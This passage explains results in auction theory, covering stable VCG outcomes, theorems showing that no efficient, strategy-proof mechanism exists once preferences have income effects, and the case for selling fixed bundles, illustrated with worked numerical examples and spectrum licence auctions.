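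A stable VCG outcome can differ from every equilibrium outcome. In the two-unit market, the seller gets 5 from agent 1 and could get no more than 5 from agent 2, so no group can do better. Yet no price per unit produces this outcome. At 2.50 each, the agents would want three units in total, and any clearing price brings the seller at least 10.

When VCG payoffs are stable, they are the best stable outcome for every buyer and the worst for the seller. Maniyar therefore looks for the most equal stable division, counting the seller as one of the parties. When buyers are substitutes, this division gives everyone the same amount, with each buyer's share capped at its marginal contribution. In the two-unit market, agent 1's marginal contribution is 11 and agent 2's is 0, so the seller and agent 1 get 8 each. In the three-agent example with values (10, 6), (8, 7) and (3, 4), the most equal stable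 division is the benchmark, because the seller's revenue of 9 already exceeds either winner's gain and no stable outcome gives the seller less.

Agents can gain by lying under this division unless it coincides with the VCG outcome. If agent 1 in the two-unit market claims to value each unit at 5.10, it still gets both, and the rule splits the reported total of 10.20 equally. Agent 1 then pays 5.10 instead of 8, so its true gain rises from 8 to 10.90. Maniyar uses Holmström's theorem to show that if agents may report any quasilinear values, every efficient and strategy-proof mechanism with stable outcomes must charge VCG payments.

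### No mechanism once there are income effects

With quasilinear preferences, the VCG mechanism is still efficient and strategy-proof, however many objects the agents want. Several theorems show that when preferences have income effects and agents want more than one object, there may be no mechanism that is Pareto efficient, strategy-proof and individually rational and makes no payments to agents who receive nothing. The minimum-price mechanism has all four properties when each agent wants only one object.

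In *Efficiency and strategy-proofness in object assignment problems with multi-demand preferences*, Kazumura and Serizawa (2016) assume that there are more agents than objects and that the objects differ. They show that no mechanism has the four properties if the family of possible preferences includes all classical preferences of agents who want only one object and at least one preference under which an agent with one object always wants more.

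They illustrate the proof with three agents and two objects. Agent 1 has quasilinear values of 20 for *a*, 18 for *b* and 40 for both. Agent 3 wants one object and values either at 9. Agent 2 also wants only one object, and the bundles in each row of the table are equally good for it:

| *a* | *b* | Nothing |
|---|---|---|
| pays 41 | pays 12 | pays 0 |
| pays 9 | pays 10 | receives 1 |
| receives 1 | pays 9 | receives 2 |
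| receives 2 | pays 0 | receives 3 |

1. An efficient mechanism must give agent 2 an object. Otherwise, whoever had *a* would give up everything it held for a refund of at most 40, and agent 2 would pay 41 for *a*.
2. Agent 1 therefore gets at most one object. If it pretended to want only *a*, all three agents would appear to want a single object, and the mechanism would have to charge the lowest equilibrium prices. These would be (9, 9), so agent 1 would get *a* for 9. If it pretended to want only *b*, it would get *b* for 10. Strategy-proofness then requires that a truthful agent 1 get *a* for 9, which gives it a gain of 11.
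3. Agent 2 must get *b*, for which it pays between 0 and 12. The seller thus earns at most 21 from the two agents.
4. If agent 1 instead got both objects for 29, it would still gain 11. Agent 2 would be at least as well off with a payment of 3 and no object, since this is as good as *b* for free. The seller would earn 26, so the original outcome was inefficient.

Agent 2's preferences are as peculiar as those in the uniqueness proof for the minimum-price mechanism, since paying 41 for *a* instead of 9 hurts the agent no more than losing 1 does. A seller who expects only ordinary loans can therefore raise the same objection. Kazumura and Serizawa note that their result does not cover identical objects, because the proof needs the variety of preferences that different objects allow.

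*Efficient and strategy-proof multi-unit object allocation problems with money* (Shinozaki, Kazumura and Serizawa, 2025) shows that no mechanism for identical units can have all four properties, even when the family of preferences has very little variety. The result requires at least two agents and two units. The family must contain all quasilinear preferences under which each further unit is worth almost as much as the one before. It must also contain at least one preference under which each further unit is worth strictly less and income effects are always positive, or always negative.

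A company whose borrowing costs keep rising has positive income effects, so ordinary financing can produce such a preference. Income effects can also be negative. For example, low-frequency licences need fewer base stations, so they can be more attractive to a company with less cash left. The difficulty arises because several agents usually share the units in an efficient outcome. An agent can then try to get a better quantity by misreporting or by trading with another winner. If each further unit is worth at least as much as the one before, a single agent typically gets all the units, and a mechanism with the four properties exists.

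Shinozaki and colleagues also report related results by others:

- Brian Baisa (2020) studied identical units when all preferences have positive income effects and agents want fewer units as the price rises. If preferences differ along a single dimension and there are only two agents or two units, a mechanism with the desired properties exists. If they differ along several dimensions, none does, even when payments to losers are allowed as long as the seller does not lose money overall.
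- Komal Malik and Debasis Mishra (2021) studied agents who have a list of acceptable bundles and find them all equally good at the same payment. No mechanism has the four properties in general. If income effects are never negative, only the VCG formula applied to willingness to pay has them.

### Bundles fixed in advance

Shinozaki and Serizawa (2025), in *Constrained efficiency and strategy-proofness in package assignment problems with money*, weaken Pareto efficiency to constrained efficiency. The seller decides which assignments of objects are allowed, and an outcome is constrained efficient if no allowed assignment improves on it. This condition is easier to meet when the seller allows fewer assignments.

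The seller can meet the one-object requirement by dividing the objects into bundles before the sale and allowing each agent at most one bundle. Each bundle then acts as a single object, so no agent can gain by misreporting if the seller charges the lowest equilibrium prices for the bundles, even with income effects.

Shinozaki and Serizawa proved that there is no other way. They assume that the family of possible preferences includes every additive preference, meaning that at any payment, an agent's willingness to pay for a bundle is the sum of its willingness to pay for each object. These preferences may have income effects, and the family may contain others, including ones with complements. A mechanism then satisfies constrained efficiency and the five properties exactly when

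1. the seller has divided all the objects into fixed bundles, no more of them than there are agents,
2. each agent gets one bundle or nothing, every bundle goes to someone, and any agent could receive any bundle, and
3. the agents pay the minimum equilibrium prices for the bundles.

A simple case shows why the bundles cannot overlap. Suppose there are two agents and two objects, and a mechanism sometimes gives agent 1 only *a* and sometimes both *a* and *b*. Whenever agent 2 has additive quasilinear values, agent 1 must pay what agent 2 loses. If agent 2 values each object at 1, agent 1 can have *a* for 1 or both for 2. If agent 2 values each at 2, these prices are 2 and 4. Now let agent 1 have preferences with these indifferences:

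| *a* | *b* | Both | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays 1.10 | pays 0.50 | pays 1.50 | receives 0.50 |
| pays 1.90 | pays 1.80 | pays 4.10 | receives 0.10 |

At the lower prices agent 1 wants only *a*, and at the higher prices it wants both objects. Since the mechanism wastes nothing, agent 2 gets *b* when it values *b* at 1 but gets nothing when it values *b* at 2. Agent 1's report is the same in both cases, so agent 2 faces the same terms. If *b* is worth buying when its value is 1, it is also worth buying when its value is 2, so the mechanism cannot be strategy-proof. Shinozaki and Serizawa's general proof uses only additive preferences and relies on equal treatment to show that all agents have access to the same bundles.

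Fixing the bundles rules out most assignments. With three agents and five objects, there are 1,024 possible assignments, including those that leave some objects unsold. A seller who uses fixed bundles can allow at most six of these.

The loss depends on how well the seller bundles the units, which it must decide before it sees any reports. In the two-unit market, selling the units separately with a limit of one each gives a total of 15, while selling them as a pair gives 16, with agent 1 paying 5. If agent 1 valued a second unit at 4 instead of 6, selling separately would still give 15, but selling the pair would give only 14. Shinozaki and Serizawa suggest putting complements in the same bundle and substitutes in different ones, which the seller can do when technology makes clear which objects are complements and which are substitutes.

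They cite many licence auctions that limited each bidder to one fixed bundle of frequencies, including the third-generation auctions in Britain, the Netherlands, Italy and Denmark, and later sales in Finland (2018 and 2020), Hong Kong (2019), Poland (2023) and Korea (2024). Regulators chose this form mainly to make collusion harder, and the theorem is another reason to use it. The British auction is only a partial example, because not every bidder could win licence A. The German and Austrian third-generation auctions let bidders buy several units, and in that setting income effects rule out an efficient and strategy-proof mechanism.
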